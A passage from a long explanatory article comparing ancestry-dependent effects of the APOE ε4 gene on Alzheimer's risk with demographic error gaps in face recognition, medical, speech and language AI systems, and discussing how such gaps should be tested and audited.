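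|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

The last three columns give the false match rate by the ethnicity of the person in the search photograph. At a threshold of 0.80, the rate for Black volunteers was more than 100 times the rate for White volunteers. At 0.70, it was only about four times as high, but the gap grew from about 5 percentage points to 39. So whether the gap looks smaller or larger at a lower threshold depends on the measure, much as ε4's effect can look different in odds ratios and absolute risks.

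The ratio at 0.80 is very imprecise. About 1,600 of the searches used photographs of White volunteers, so a rate of 0.04% probably means one false match. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce the overall difference (P < 0.001).

The ratio between two groups' false match rates grows with the threshold because a small shift in average scores makes a larger relative difference farther out in the tail. Suppose that the best-scoring stranger in a search averages 0.60 in one group and 0.66 in the other, and that these scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.06 in both groups. At a threshold of 0.70, 4.8% of searches in the first group and 25% in the second produce false matches, a ratio of about 5. At 0.80, the rates are 0.04% and 1%, a ratio of about 23.

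### Why the two kinds of mistake follow different patterns

A missed match happens when an algorithm gives two photographs of the same person too low a similarity score, for instance because of glare or a turned head. A false match happens when it gives photographs of two different people too high a score. If an algorithm gives higher scores to every pair of faces in a group, including pairs that show the same person, that group will have fewer missed matches and more false ones.

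At the strictest threshold, 0.90, the algorithm missed 2.1% of Asian volunteers, compared with 8.7% of White and 13.1% of Black volunteers. But at 0.80, its false-match rate was about 100 times as high for Asian volunteers as for White ones. Counting only missed matches would have made the algorithm appear to work best for Asian people.

Black volunteers seem to have had the worst of both, with the most missed matches at 0.90 and the most false ones at 0.80. But this result combines two quite different patterns:

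| | Missed matches at 0.90 | False matches at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| White men | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| White women | 7.9% | 0.1% |

False matches were almost entirely a problem for Black women. The algorithm missed Black men more often, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.051). The laboratory also reports a higher false-match rate for women (3.8%) than for men (1.5%), a gap that comes from the results for Black women. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, and White volunteers had almost no false matches.

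The false-match rate at 0.80 also varied by age, from 5.2% for volunteers in their twenties to 0.1% for those aged 42 or over. The groups are small, with 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and each person supplied about ten photographs. One volunteer with a common face type could therefore account for several of the false matches.

In a police search, a false match harms a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect, rather than the person in the crime-scene photograph. The two usually belong to the same group, so whom the police search for affects which groups false matches harm. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.70, 37% of the top-ranked strangers were Black women, who made up about 17% of the database.

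The laboratory then reweighted the searches to match arrests in England and Wales. Asian men accounted for 7% of these arrests but 27% of the top-ranked strangers, while White men accounted for 69% of arrests and 29% of the strangers. The share of searches that returned any stranger fell from 34% to 13% with the same algorithm and threshold, because an overall error rate depends on the mix of people searched.

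Real searches are harder than these. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many stills from security cameras. The real database is also about 100 times larger, with more than 19 million custody photographs (Wilding and Boffey, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*). If every added photograph carried the same small chance of a false match, a rate of 2.7% among 180,000 photographs would rise to about 94% among 19 million. This calculation is crude, but it shows why the laboratory's rates should not be read as those of the live system. The test also covered only the algorithm, while in real searches officers review the candidates it returns.

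### A newer algorithm on the same photographs

The version of Cognitec's software in the police database dates from 2020, and the company has updated the software several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

The laboratory used the same photographs to test an algorithm made by Idemia, which the Home Office has chosen for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that every pair of photographs of the same person scored at least 3,981, while no pair of photographs of different people scored above 3,051. (Idemia's scores use a different scale from Cognitec's.) With any threshold between those scores, the algorithm made no errors in any group.

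The laboratory also looked at thresholds outside this range, because results with no errors cannot show a difference between groups. The table compares the two algorithms at settings where their overall false-match rates are similar.

| Algorithm and threshold | Everyone | White | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Idemia, 2,212 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
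| Cognitec, 0.75 | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Idemia, 1,860 | 10.0% | 7.8% | 11.9% | 15.6% |

Idemia's algorithm is more accurate and spreads its false matches much more evenly, with a rate for Black volunteers about 1.5 times that for White volunteers. At a threshold of 2,212, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups.

Rates of missed matches still differed between groups when the threshold was very high. At a setting that missed 5% of volunteers overall, the algorithm missed 2.6% of Asian, 4.8% of White and 7.5% of Black volunteers. It missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men, whereas Cognitec missed Black men at a higher rate than Black women. These differences between Black men and women are only of borderline significance, but they are a reason to doubt that some faces are harder for every algorithm.

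Some caution is also needed about the perfect range, because the laboratory identified it from the same searches it used to describe performance. Blurred photographs could lower the scores of true matches, and the sample could have missed a rare fault. If the algorithm failed for one Black woman in 30, there would be a 13% chance that none of the 60 volunteers was affected. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), officials will use this test and other evidence to choose the settings, and will monitor how fair the service is in use.

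An earlier test of an algorithm from NEC, another supplier, had similar results. Computer Weekly reports that the laboratory found no significant difference between demographic groups at a threshold of 0.6. A significant imbalance appeared at 0.58 and 0.56, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. A claim that a face recognition system is fair or biased therefore means little without the threshold.

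### How the police use the results

Police forces have an incentive to choose a low threshold because it gives them more leads. Wilding and Boffey report that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the Cognitec system in a form they knew was biased, after complaining that a more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects.

In November 2026 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported on how forces use such searches. According to CaraComp, police made 291,341 of them in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The 74% includes any false matches, so it doesn't measure how often searches found the right person. In the laboratory's test, a third of searches for people who were not in the database still returned someone at a threshold of 0.70.

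Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. They found that some officers uploaded blurred photographs or ones with several faces, and that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and that they had to look for other evidence before acting. Human review could in principle remove most false matches before they harm anyone, but only if reviewers do not assume the algorithm is right.

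### Medical algorithms

The best-known medical case involves a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one hospital. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

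The program predicted the cost of a patient's care about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. Ranking patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. A disaggregated evaluation that compared predicted costs with actual costs would have shown no problem. The researchers found the gap only because they had a separate measure of health.

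In medical imaging, the error that worries doctors most is usually a missed disease. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and counted how often a model reported no finding for a patient whose records listed a disease. This happened more often to women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, the American public insurance for those with low incomes. It happened even more often to patients in some combinations of these groups, such as Hispanic women.

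The groups with more missed disease tended to have fewer false alarms, which is what would happen if the models gave those groups lower risk scores overall rather than just reading their X-rays less accurately. In *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) objected that the study could not rule out a problem in the data. Software had extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' written reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups. The groups also differed in age and in how common each disease was, which alone can make error rates unequal.

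Newer models also have error rates that differ by group. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used five X-ray collections from several countries to test models that learn from X-rays paired with text, without a separate set of diagnostic labels. The models could match specialists on average, but compared with radiologists they underdiagnosed women and Black patients, and Black women more than either group as a whole. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise simply because Black women's X-rays are harder to read, since radiologists should then have struggled with them as well.

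### Speech and language

Researchers usually measure speech recognition errors as the share of words that a program gets wrong. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers.

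All five programs made more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers. Microsoft's had the lowest error rates, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for White speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. The gap was smaller for Microsoft's program, at 12 percentage points compared with 22 for Apple's, but both programs' error rates were nearly twice as high for Black speakers. The White speakers all came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, so region and recording conditions could account for part of the difference.

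Speech recognition has since expanded to many more languages. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) introduced a system for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had covered before. The system got fewer than 10% of characters wrong in 78% of the languages it covers. Error rates were higher for speakers of the remaining languages, which number roughly 350 if the total is 1,600.

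Error rates are easier to compare for language models, because researchers can ask the same question in different languages. In *MMLU-ProX*, Xuan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 36 models identical exam questions in 29 languages. The models did well in widely used languages but scored up to 24.3 percentage points lower in languages with little written material to learn from. Poor translations could have caused some of the errors, although experts had reviewed the questions.

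Differences also appear within one language. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Lin, Mao and colleagues hired speakers of African American English to rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. Almost all the models they tested did worse on the rewritten versions. Newer models now outperform those tested in both studies, and the gaps may be smaller, but a higher average score would not show that they are.

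### How common large gaps are

Nobody has measured error rates by group in a random sample of AI systems. Auditors tend to choose systems they suspect, which makes large gaps look more common than they are. Companies that volunteer for testing, on the other hand, may send their best products. NIST's 2019 study comes closest to a survey because it covered many algorithms. Large relative differences in false matches were common among them, but some of the most accurate algorithms for searching databases showed no detectable difference.

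The systems with small gaps, Microsoft's retested program, NEC's algorithm at 0.6 and Idemia's in the middle of its range, all made very few mistakes, which left little room for a gap in percentage points. However, high accuracy doesn't guarantee a small gap. At a threshold of 0.80, the Cognitec algorithm found the right person 99% of the time, but its false-match rate was 9.9% for Black women and zero for White men.

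These measurements do not identify the cause of the differences between groups, and neither do the *APOE* comparisons. Belloy and colleagues found that ε4 had a higher odds ratio in White than in Black participants, but did not determine whether nearby DNA, other illnesses or recruitment was responsible. The Cognitec algorithm's false matches among Black women could come from a shortage of Black women's faces in its training data, from the way cameras record dark skin or from the custody photographs in the database. Idemia's algorithm had a much smaller gap on the same photographs, so the cameras and the custody photographs are less likely to be the full explanation. But the two algorithms differ in age, design and training data, so the comparison cannot identify which of these caused the difference in their gaps.

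## Studies that isolate the cause of a group difference

To find the cause of a difference between groups, researchers need to compare cases that differ in little besides the suspected cause. AI developers can create such cases by retraining a model on different data or by running it twice on the same patient's data with one detail changed. Geneticists cannot change anyone's ancestry, so they look for people in whom inheritance has already separated one possible cause from the others.

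### Two ancestries in one genome

Most African Americans and Puerto Ricans have both African and European ancestors, so their chromosomes contain stretches of DNA from each. A parent with one African and one European stretch around *APOE* passes on one of them more or less at random, so siblings who grow up in the same home can differ in local ancestry. If ε4's effect depends on the ancestry of the stretch it sits on, differences between communities in diet, schooling or medical care are unlikely to explain this.

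Rajabli, Feliciano and colleagues (2018), in *Ancestral origin of ApoE ε4 Alzheimer disease risk*, looked for this pattern in 5,496 African Americans and 389 Puerto Ricans. They compared a stretch of two million DNA letters around *APOE* with reference genomes to label each person's two copies as African, European or Native American. They excluded people whose ancestry changed partway along the stretch.

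The team then built a model that predicted Alzheimer's from age, sex, ancestry and *APOE* genotype, and tested whether letting ε4's effect vary with ancestry improved the fit. The fit improved significantly when the effect could vary with local ancestry (P = 0.019 in Puerto Ricans and 0.005 in African Americans), but not when it could vary with global ancestry (P = 0.49 and 0.65).

In African Americans, each African copy of the stretch multiplied ε4's odds ratio by about 0.75 (0.61–0.91). If the odds ratio were 4.0 in someone with two European copies, it would be 3.0 with one African copy and about 2.3 with two. The figure for Puerto Ricans was 0.2, but its confidence interval (0.05–0.76) ranges from a modest weakening of ε4's effect to its near elimination.

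This test counts a person's African stretches without checking whether ε4 is on one of them. The team therefore ran a second analysis that treated each gene copy separately and compared ε4 with ε3 on the same background, still adjusting for global ancestry:

| Group | Background of the gene copy | Copies studied | Odds ratio, ε4 compared with ε3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rican | European | 307 | 4.49 (2.2–9.2) |
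| Puerto Rican | African | 67 | 1.26 (0.4–3.7) |
| African American | European | 1,341 | 3.05 (2.4–3.9) |
| African American | African | 5,587 | 2.34 (1.8–3.0) |

In both groups, ε4 had a higher odds ratio on the European background. But the intervals are wide, and the one for the African background in Puerto Ricans includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in White Americans. A direct comparison of the two backgrounds gave P-values of 0.059 in Puerto Ricans and 0.068 in African Americans. The paper calls these differences nominally significant, although both P-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05. Because two separate samples show a difference in the same direction, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone, and a standard method of combining them gives a P-value of about 0.01.

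One interval in the table also looks wrong. The team's P-value for ε4 on the African background in African Americans is so small (9.2 × 10⁻⁴⁵) that the interval should be about 2.1 to 2.6, not 1.8 to 3.0. The narrower interval also reproduces the 0.068, so the mistake is probably in the interval and does not affect the comparison.

The difference was clearest among African Americans with two copies of ε4 or two of ε3. In this group, ε4 had an odds ratio of 18.4 on the European background and 6.5 on the African background (P = 0.003). The team could not repeat the comparison in Puerto Ricans because only 12 of them had two copies of ε4.

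It is harder to tell how much of the difference between populations local ancestry explains. For one copy of ε4, Belloy and colleagues found odds ratios of 3.46 in White participants and 2.18 in Black participants. The difference by local ancestry in the table, from 2.34 to 3.05, covers a little over half of that gap on a logarithmic scale. For two copies, the difference in the table, from 6.5 to 18.4, is larger than the whole gap Belloy and colleagues found between Black participants (6.49) and White participants (13.04). These comparisons are crude because the studies defined the odds ratios differently. Local ancestry could explain the whole difference between populations, or other factors could also contribute.

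### Global ancestry as a stand-in for social causes

Rajabli's team used global ancestry as a proxy for cultural and environmental differences. Because ε4's effect did not vary with global ancestry, they concluded that DNA near *APOE* was a more likely cause of the difference than non-genetic factors. There is fairly good evidence that nearby DNA matters, but much weaker evidence that social conditions do not.

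People in the same group share many social conditions whatever their exact ancestry. Two African Americans, one with 75% African ancestry and the other with 95%, may have attended the same segregated school and seen the same doctors. If segregation had changed ε4's effect equally in both, a test of global ancestry among African Americans would not have detected the change.

Global ancestry also varies too little among African Americans for a sensitive test of its effect. In Belloy and colleagues' sample, 96.4% of Black participants had at least 75% African ancestry. A P-value of 0.65 in such a narrow range is weak evidence that global ancestry has no effect, and Belloy's team found that ε4's odds ratio fell as African ancestry rose.

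Even a positive result would have been ambiguous, as Rajabli's team acknowledge, because global ancestry also reflects genes on other chromosomes that might interact with ε4. It is better to measure social conditions directly, which their models did not do. *Global and local ancestry modulate APOE association with Alzheimer's neuropathology* (Naslavsky, Suemoto and colleagues, 2022) cites a Cuban study in which people with more African ancestry had worse cognitive scores, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic factors. Global ancestry did carry social information in that study, but it was not needed as a proxy once socioeconomic factors were measured directly.

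### Later tests of local ancestry

*Local ancestry at APOE modifies Alzheimer's disease risk in Caribbean Hispanics* (Blue, Horimoto and colleagues, 2019) partly supports the 2018 result. Among 3,067 Caribbean Hispanics, those with African ancestry at *APOE* had 39% lower odds of Alzheimer's than those with European ancestry there, after adjustment for *APOE* genotype, age and global ancestry.

This supports the idea that something near *APOE* affects risk, but it differs from Rajabli's finding. A stretch of African ancestry there could lower the odds by 39% in everyone, with or without ε4. If the odds of disease on the European background are 0.10 without ε4 and 0.30 with it, lowering both by 39% gives 0.061 and 0.183, so ε4's odds ratio is 3 on either background. A risk model would then need to include local ancestry but could keep a single weight for ε4. If Rajabli's team are right, the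 weight for ε4 has to depend on local ancestry.

A larger analysis of 12,221 Hispanic and Latino people found no sign that either local or global ancestry changed ε4's link with dementia. The odds ratio for ε4 still ranged from 2.2 in Caribbean Hispanics to 6.1 in Peruvians and Bolivians (2.7–13.8). Cheung and colleagues' blood tests did not show a significant effect of local ancestry either. There is therefore good evidence that local ancestry explains part of the difference, but it is not yet conclusive.

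If the explanation is right, "African ancestry at *APOE*" must be a proxy for particular variants. Rajabli's team looked for them by comparing the DNA around ε4 in Yoruba people from Nigeria with that in Japanese people and in Americans of European descent. Because ε4 carries a high risk in Japanese and European populations, they reasoned that a protective variant should distinguish the Yoruba from both other groups. They found 43 variants that did. None of them changes a protein, which suggests that the responsible DNA affects how active *APOE* is.

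*A locus at 19q13.31 significantly reduces the ApoE ε4 risk* has since identified a more specific candidate, a variant of African origin about two million DNA letters from *APOE*. Nasciben, Van Booven and colleagues (2025) report in *African-origin protective haplotype for Alzheimer's disease in APOEε4 carriers* that the variant is associated with up to 75% lower risk in people with two copies of ε4. In brain samples from 13 people, they found signs that the DNA around this variant folds over and touches the region that switches *APOE* on.

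People with the same local ancestry can differ in whether they carry this variant. If the variant accounts for much of the protection, a model that used local ancestry would still misestimate their risk, much as a model that used self-reported race would misestimate risk for people of the same race whose local ancestry differs.

### Amyloid plaques in autopsied brains

Doctors may diagnose Alzheimer's less accurately in some groups, so some researchers examine brains after death instead. The University of São Paulo has a large collection of brains from a city whose people have very mixed ancestry. Three teams have used it to study whether ε4's link to Alzheimer's pathology differs by race or ancestry, and their results conflict.

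The largest analysis, *Sex Differences in Amyloid Pathology by Race, Ancestry, and Apolipoprotein E ε4* (Abu Raya, Suemoto and colleagues, 2026), covered 2,268 people, 1,460 of whom had a known *APOE* genotype. Relatives reported each person's race, and the researchers counted mixed-race people as Black. ε4 multiplied the odds of a higher plaque score by 2.9 in White people and by 5.5 in Black people.

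That is the reverse of the usual pattern for diagnosed Alzheimer's. It arises because Black people without ε4 had about half the odds of White non-carriers (odds ratio 0.47), while Black and White carriers did not differ significantly. Compared with White non-carriers, Black carriers had about 2.6 times the odds (0.47 × 5.5), close to the 2.9 for White carriers. In Tang and colleagues' Manhattan study, carriers in different groups also had similar risks, but the odds ratio for ε4 was lower in African Americans because non-carriers were at higher risk.

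The paper's discussion describes ε4's effect as weaker in people with more African ancestry, which does not fit the paper's own odds ratios. The study measured only global ancestry, in 578 people, and mostly compared people with at least 2% African ancestry to everyone else, so it cannot test whether local ancestry is responsible.

Naslavsky and colleagues measured local ancestry in 309 people from the same collection. Among people with European ancestry at both copies of *APOE*, ε4 carriers scored 0.61 points higher than non-carriers on a four-step plaque scale (interval 0.27 to 0.95). Among people with non-European ancestry at both copies, the difference was 0.09 points, but this comparison included only 17 carriers and 24 non-carriers. Its interval, −0.51 to 0.69, includes the European estimate, so the data are compatible both with no effect on a non-European background and with the same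 effect as on a European one.

The third analysis, *Apolipoprotein E and Alzheimer's disease pathology in a diverse autopsy study*, covered 1,391 people and found that ε4's associations with pathology were similar in White and Black people. All three analyses used brains from one collection, but ε4 looks stronger in Black people in one analysis, weaker on a non-European background in another, and about equally strong in Black and White people in the third.

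The methods differ in ways that could affect the results. Before looking at local ancestry, Naslavsky's team excluded everyone with signs of another brain disease, which left 400 of 1,333 people. Abu Raya's team adjusted for the spread of tau tangles, the other hallmark of Alzheimer's. If ε4 promotes both plaques and tangles, comparing people with equally advanced tangles changes its measured effect on plaques, perhaps by different amounts in each group. The autopsies cannot show whether Rajabli's explanation is correct until someone measures local ancestry in many more ε4 carriers.

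### *APOE* activity in brain cells

Researchers can also test the explanation by looking for a mechanism. If DNA near ε4 controls how much of the protein cells make, brains with different local ancestry should contain different amounts of *APOE* RNA, the working copy cells make of an active gene.

In *Unraveling changes in mitochondrial processes influenced by ancestry in APOEε4 carriers*, Muniz Moreno, Celis and colleagues (2026) measured RNA in the brains of 17 people who had died with Alzheimer's. All had two copies of ε4, which sat on stretches of DNA of European ancestry in ten people and African ancestry in seven. *APOE* was more active on the European background in some groups of astrocytes (support cells) and microglia (immune cells), but more active on the African background in three groups of neurons.

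The study analyzed 112,464 cells, but they came from only 17 people, so the effective sample is far smaller than the cell count. Eleven of these brains had also appeared in the same research team's earlier studies, so the new result is only partly a replication. Because everyone in the study had Alzheimer's, the differences in activity could result from how the disease developed rather than cause it.

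The paper also contains an unresolved contradiction about these people's ancestry. The text says that local and global ancestry matched in every brain, but the list of samples gives four people with European DNA at *APOE* a global ancestry that is 94–99% African. If the list is right, those four are especially useful, because they help separate the effect of the DNA around *APOE* from that of the rest of the genome. If the text is right, every brain with European DNA at *APOE* came from a person of European ancestry, and the study cannot separate the effect of local ancestry from that of anything else that differs between the two groups.

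Results for ε3 complicate this explanation. Moura, Celis and colleagues (2025), in *Local ancestry in Apoe3*, studied eight brains with two copies of ε3, four on the European background and four on the African. *APOE* was more active on the European background in one group of neurons, but more active on the African background in astrocytes and microglia. In those last two cell types, the same researchers had seen the opposite for ε4. European DNA near *APOE* therefore does not make every version of the gene more active.

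A Brazilian team got a different result for ε3 in *The prefrontal cortex of homozygous ε3 APOE carriers with local African ancestry* (Santos, Naslavsky and colleagues, 2025). Using 49 tissue samples, they found that people with two copies of ε3 had about twice as much *APOE* RNA on the European background as on the African one (P = 0.039). They measured whole tissue, which mixes many kinds of cell, so the two results need not conflict. But they found no significant difference in people with one copy each of ε3 and ε4, so the study doesn't support the idea that local ancestry controls ε4.

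All of these studies compare different people's brains, whereas experiments on cells can change one thing at a time. In *Examining APOE4 overexpression effects in iAstrocytes across European and African ancestries*, researchers grew astrocytes from the cells of patients with two copies of ε4. They gave some of the astrocytes extra ε4 activity and left others as a control. Early results show that the extra activity changed which other genes were active, including some linked to inflammation. This is evidence of cause and effect in cultured cells, but showing that the change makes a person more likely to develop dementia would take much more evidence.

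### Changing the training data

Such experiments are much easier with AI models, because developers can train the same model many times and change only one factor. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained image models to recognize chest diseases in two public collections of X-rays, varying the proportion of women in the training images from 0% to 100%.

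The models ranked women's X-rays less accurately when trained mostly or only on men's, and men's less accurately when trained mostly or only on women's. Even when one sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was lower than with a balanced set. The team varied the sex ratio and repeated the training many times, so the ratio must have caused these differences. Testing a single finished model separately on each sex could not have shown that the ratio was the cause.

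The models in that study are now several generations old, and later work found that the result does not apply to every task. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment on Alzheimer's disease using brain scans and found no strong link between the sex ratio of the training data and how well their models did for men and women. One possible reason is that the signs of Alzheimer's in a brain scan differ less between the sexes than the signs of lung disease in a chest X-ray.

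Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) studied chest X-rays in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* They found that imbalance in the training data was not the only cause of the gaps between women and men, and that the gaps differed considerably between the two datasets they used. To test whether breast tissue caused the gaps by obscuring part of the image, they cropped the breasts out of the X-rays. The gaps remained, so the experiment did not support this biological explanation.

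Retraining can also help show whether a model's errors come from a shortage of data or from an input whose effect differs between groups. In the earlier worked example, the true risk for ε4 carriers was 27.8% in the large group and 19.5% in the small one, and a model without the group label predicted 26.6% for both. If the developers rebalanced the data so that each group supplied half of the carriers, the prediction would fall to about 23.7%, which is about 4 percentage points too low for the large group and 4 too high for the small one. Rebalancing would therefore reduce the error for the small group but increase it for the large one. When more data from a group improves predictions for that group without worsening them for the others, a shortage of data is the more likely cause.

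Sometimes a group difference is caused by a factor that nobody had thought of as differing between groups. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias*, Lotter (2024) studied the tendency of chest X-ray models to miss disease more often in some racial groups. Technical details of how hospitals take and process the images turned out to help a model recognize a patient's race. Correcting for such details, without using anyone's race, reduced the gap in missed disease. Race was partly a proxy for how the X-ray was taken, as it may partly be a proxy for local ancestry in studies of ε4.

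### Changing only the patient's described identity

Language models allow an even simpler experiment. Researchers can write one description of a patient, change only the words that describe who the patient is, and compare the answers. If the average answer over many repetitions differs between the versions, those words caused the difference, because the symptoms and test results are the same.

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a patient's stated identity changes the answers language models give about the same case. The study gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half invented, each in 32 versions. One version left out the patient's identity, and the others described the patient by characteristics such as race, income, housing, gender identity or sexual orientation. The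 models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors considered appropriate. They recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having a high income than for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

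Newer models have replaced the nine that Omar's team tested, so these rates may not apply to them. The experiment also measures only the effect of an explicit label. Real patients differ in how they describe their symptoms and in what doctors write about them, and a model could respond to those differences even if the record never mentions race or income. A model could also ignore every label and still read some groups' X-rays badly.

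A model can be right to change its answer when the patient's identity changes. A patient's sex can be relevant to the likely cause of abdominal pain, so a model that gave men and women identical answers might be worse. Omar's team therefore compared the models' answers with doctors' judgments as well as with the answers to the version that left out identity.

This test could be misleading by itself, because it shows whether a group label affects a model's answer but not whether it should. In the worked example, the model that gives every ε4 carrier the same prediction would pass, since changing the patient's group would not change its prediction, even though it overestimates risk for carriers in the small group. A model that predicted risk correctly in both groups would fail, because it would give different answers for patients from different groups whose records were otherwise identical.

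### The danger of making engineering faults look natural

These experiments bring out the most serious objection to comparing *APOE* with AI models, which is that the gaps in models often come from choices about which images to collect, which outcome to predict and where to set a threshold. The effect of ε4 is biological, and no one chose to make it larger in some people than in others. If a company could say that its model fails for some groups "just as a gene does", a fault that it could repair might look like a fact of nature.

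Microsoft's gender classifier made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women when researchers retested it after the software had changed. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the gap between groups in a hospital program to its developers' decision to predict the cost of care instead of illness. A buyer who assumed either gap was biological would have had no reason to ask for a better program.

Doctors have already made this type of mistake with a much simpler model. They estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. For years, a widely used equation gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than it gave other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex. Its developers had seen a difference in their data, and a common explanation was that Black people had more muscle. The adjustment could make Black patients with failing kidneys look healthier than they were and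 delay their referral for a transplant.

In 2021 Inker, Eneanya and colleagues published replacement equations in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. The new equation based on creatinine alone still underestimated kidney function somewhat in Black participants and overestimated it in others. An equation that added a second blood marker, cystatin C, was more accurate and had smaller differences between the groups. Measuring something closer to kidney function improved the estimates more than either including race or removing it.

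That case supports the objection, but it also suggests a reply. The comparison with *APOE* can be about a shared problem, without claiming that gaps in models are biological. One rule fitted to everyone can be wrong for some groups because the relation between input and outcome differs between groups. The cause may be a DNA variant, the way a hospital takes X-rays or the amount a health system spends on its patients.

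Genetic researchers first studied differences between racial and ethnic groups, then the ancestry of one stretch of DNA, and are now investigating single variants within and beyond that stretch. The group label became less useful with each step. Experiments on AI models have similarly moved from sex or race to the make-up of the training data and the technical details of an image. In both fields, the group label is a sign that there may be a more specific cause, rather than an explanation in itself.

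The reply has a limit, because people often don't look past the label. Someone who hears only that "ε4 is weaker in Black people" and that "the model is worse for Black people" may reasonably conclude that the two differences have the same sort of cause. To prevent this, anyone comparing them has to say what is known about the cause of each, even when little is known.

Even if the effect of ε4 does differ by ancestry, developers are still responsible for a dementia model that gets that effect wrong. They choose how much weight the model gives ε4, whether that weight is the same for everyone, and whether to check it in each group.

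## How an audit should look for group differences

Developers auditing a model for group differences choose which error matters and name the groups before they see any results. Then they estimate each group's errors, test whether the groups differ, look for the cause, search for groups that nobody had named, and repeat the audit once the model is in use. They decide on the error and the groups first because someone who has seen the results can usually find a measure on which the groups look equal, or a small group that by chance looks badly treated.

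### Choosing the error

The error an audit should compare across groups depends on how people use the model's output. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, identified which error to compare for three kinds of hospital model. Hospitals use the first kind to predict which patients will return within 30 days and to decide who gets extra support at home. Missed cases matter more here, because a missed patient may become seriously ill, while a false alarm wastes a nurse's visit.

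Missed cases matter even more for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In septic shock, each hour's delay in effective treatment is associated with about 7.6% lower survival. But frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore real ones, so an auditor should compare missed cases at a fixed rate of alarms. The third kind predicts the risk of death in intensive care. Doctors use that number when talking to families about the goals of treatment, so calibration matters most.

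The choice can reverse an audit's conclusion. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognize an enlarged heart, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. They tested it on a tenth of them:

| Patients | X-rays | AUROC | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 12,635 | 0.85 | 43% | 6% | 87% |
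| Black | 1,164 | 0.86 | 60% | 11% | 83% |

An auditor who compared AUROCs would see almost no difference between Black and White patients. If the auditor compared accuracy instead, the model would look worse for Black patients. But the model missed a larger share of enlarged hearts in White patients (57%) than in Black patients (40%).

Two groups can have the same AUROC even if a single cut-off catches a far larger share of cases in one of them. The accuracy figures imply that roughly 21% of the Black patients' X-rays and 14% of the White patients' showed an enlarged heart. A higher base rate can raise both sensitivity and the false-positive rate even when every predicted risk is correct, so the gap in sensitivity doesn't prove that the model is faulty. The gap would still matter to a doctor using the model to rule out heart disease.

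### Naming the groups

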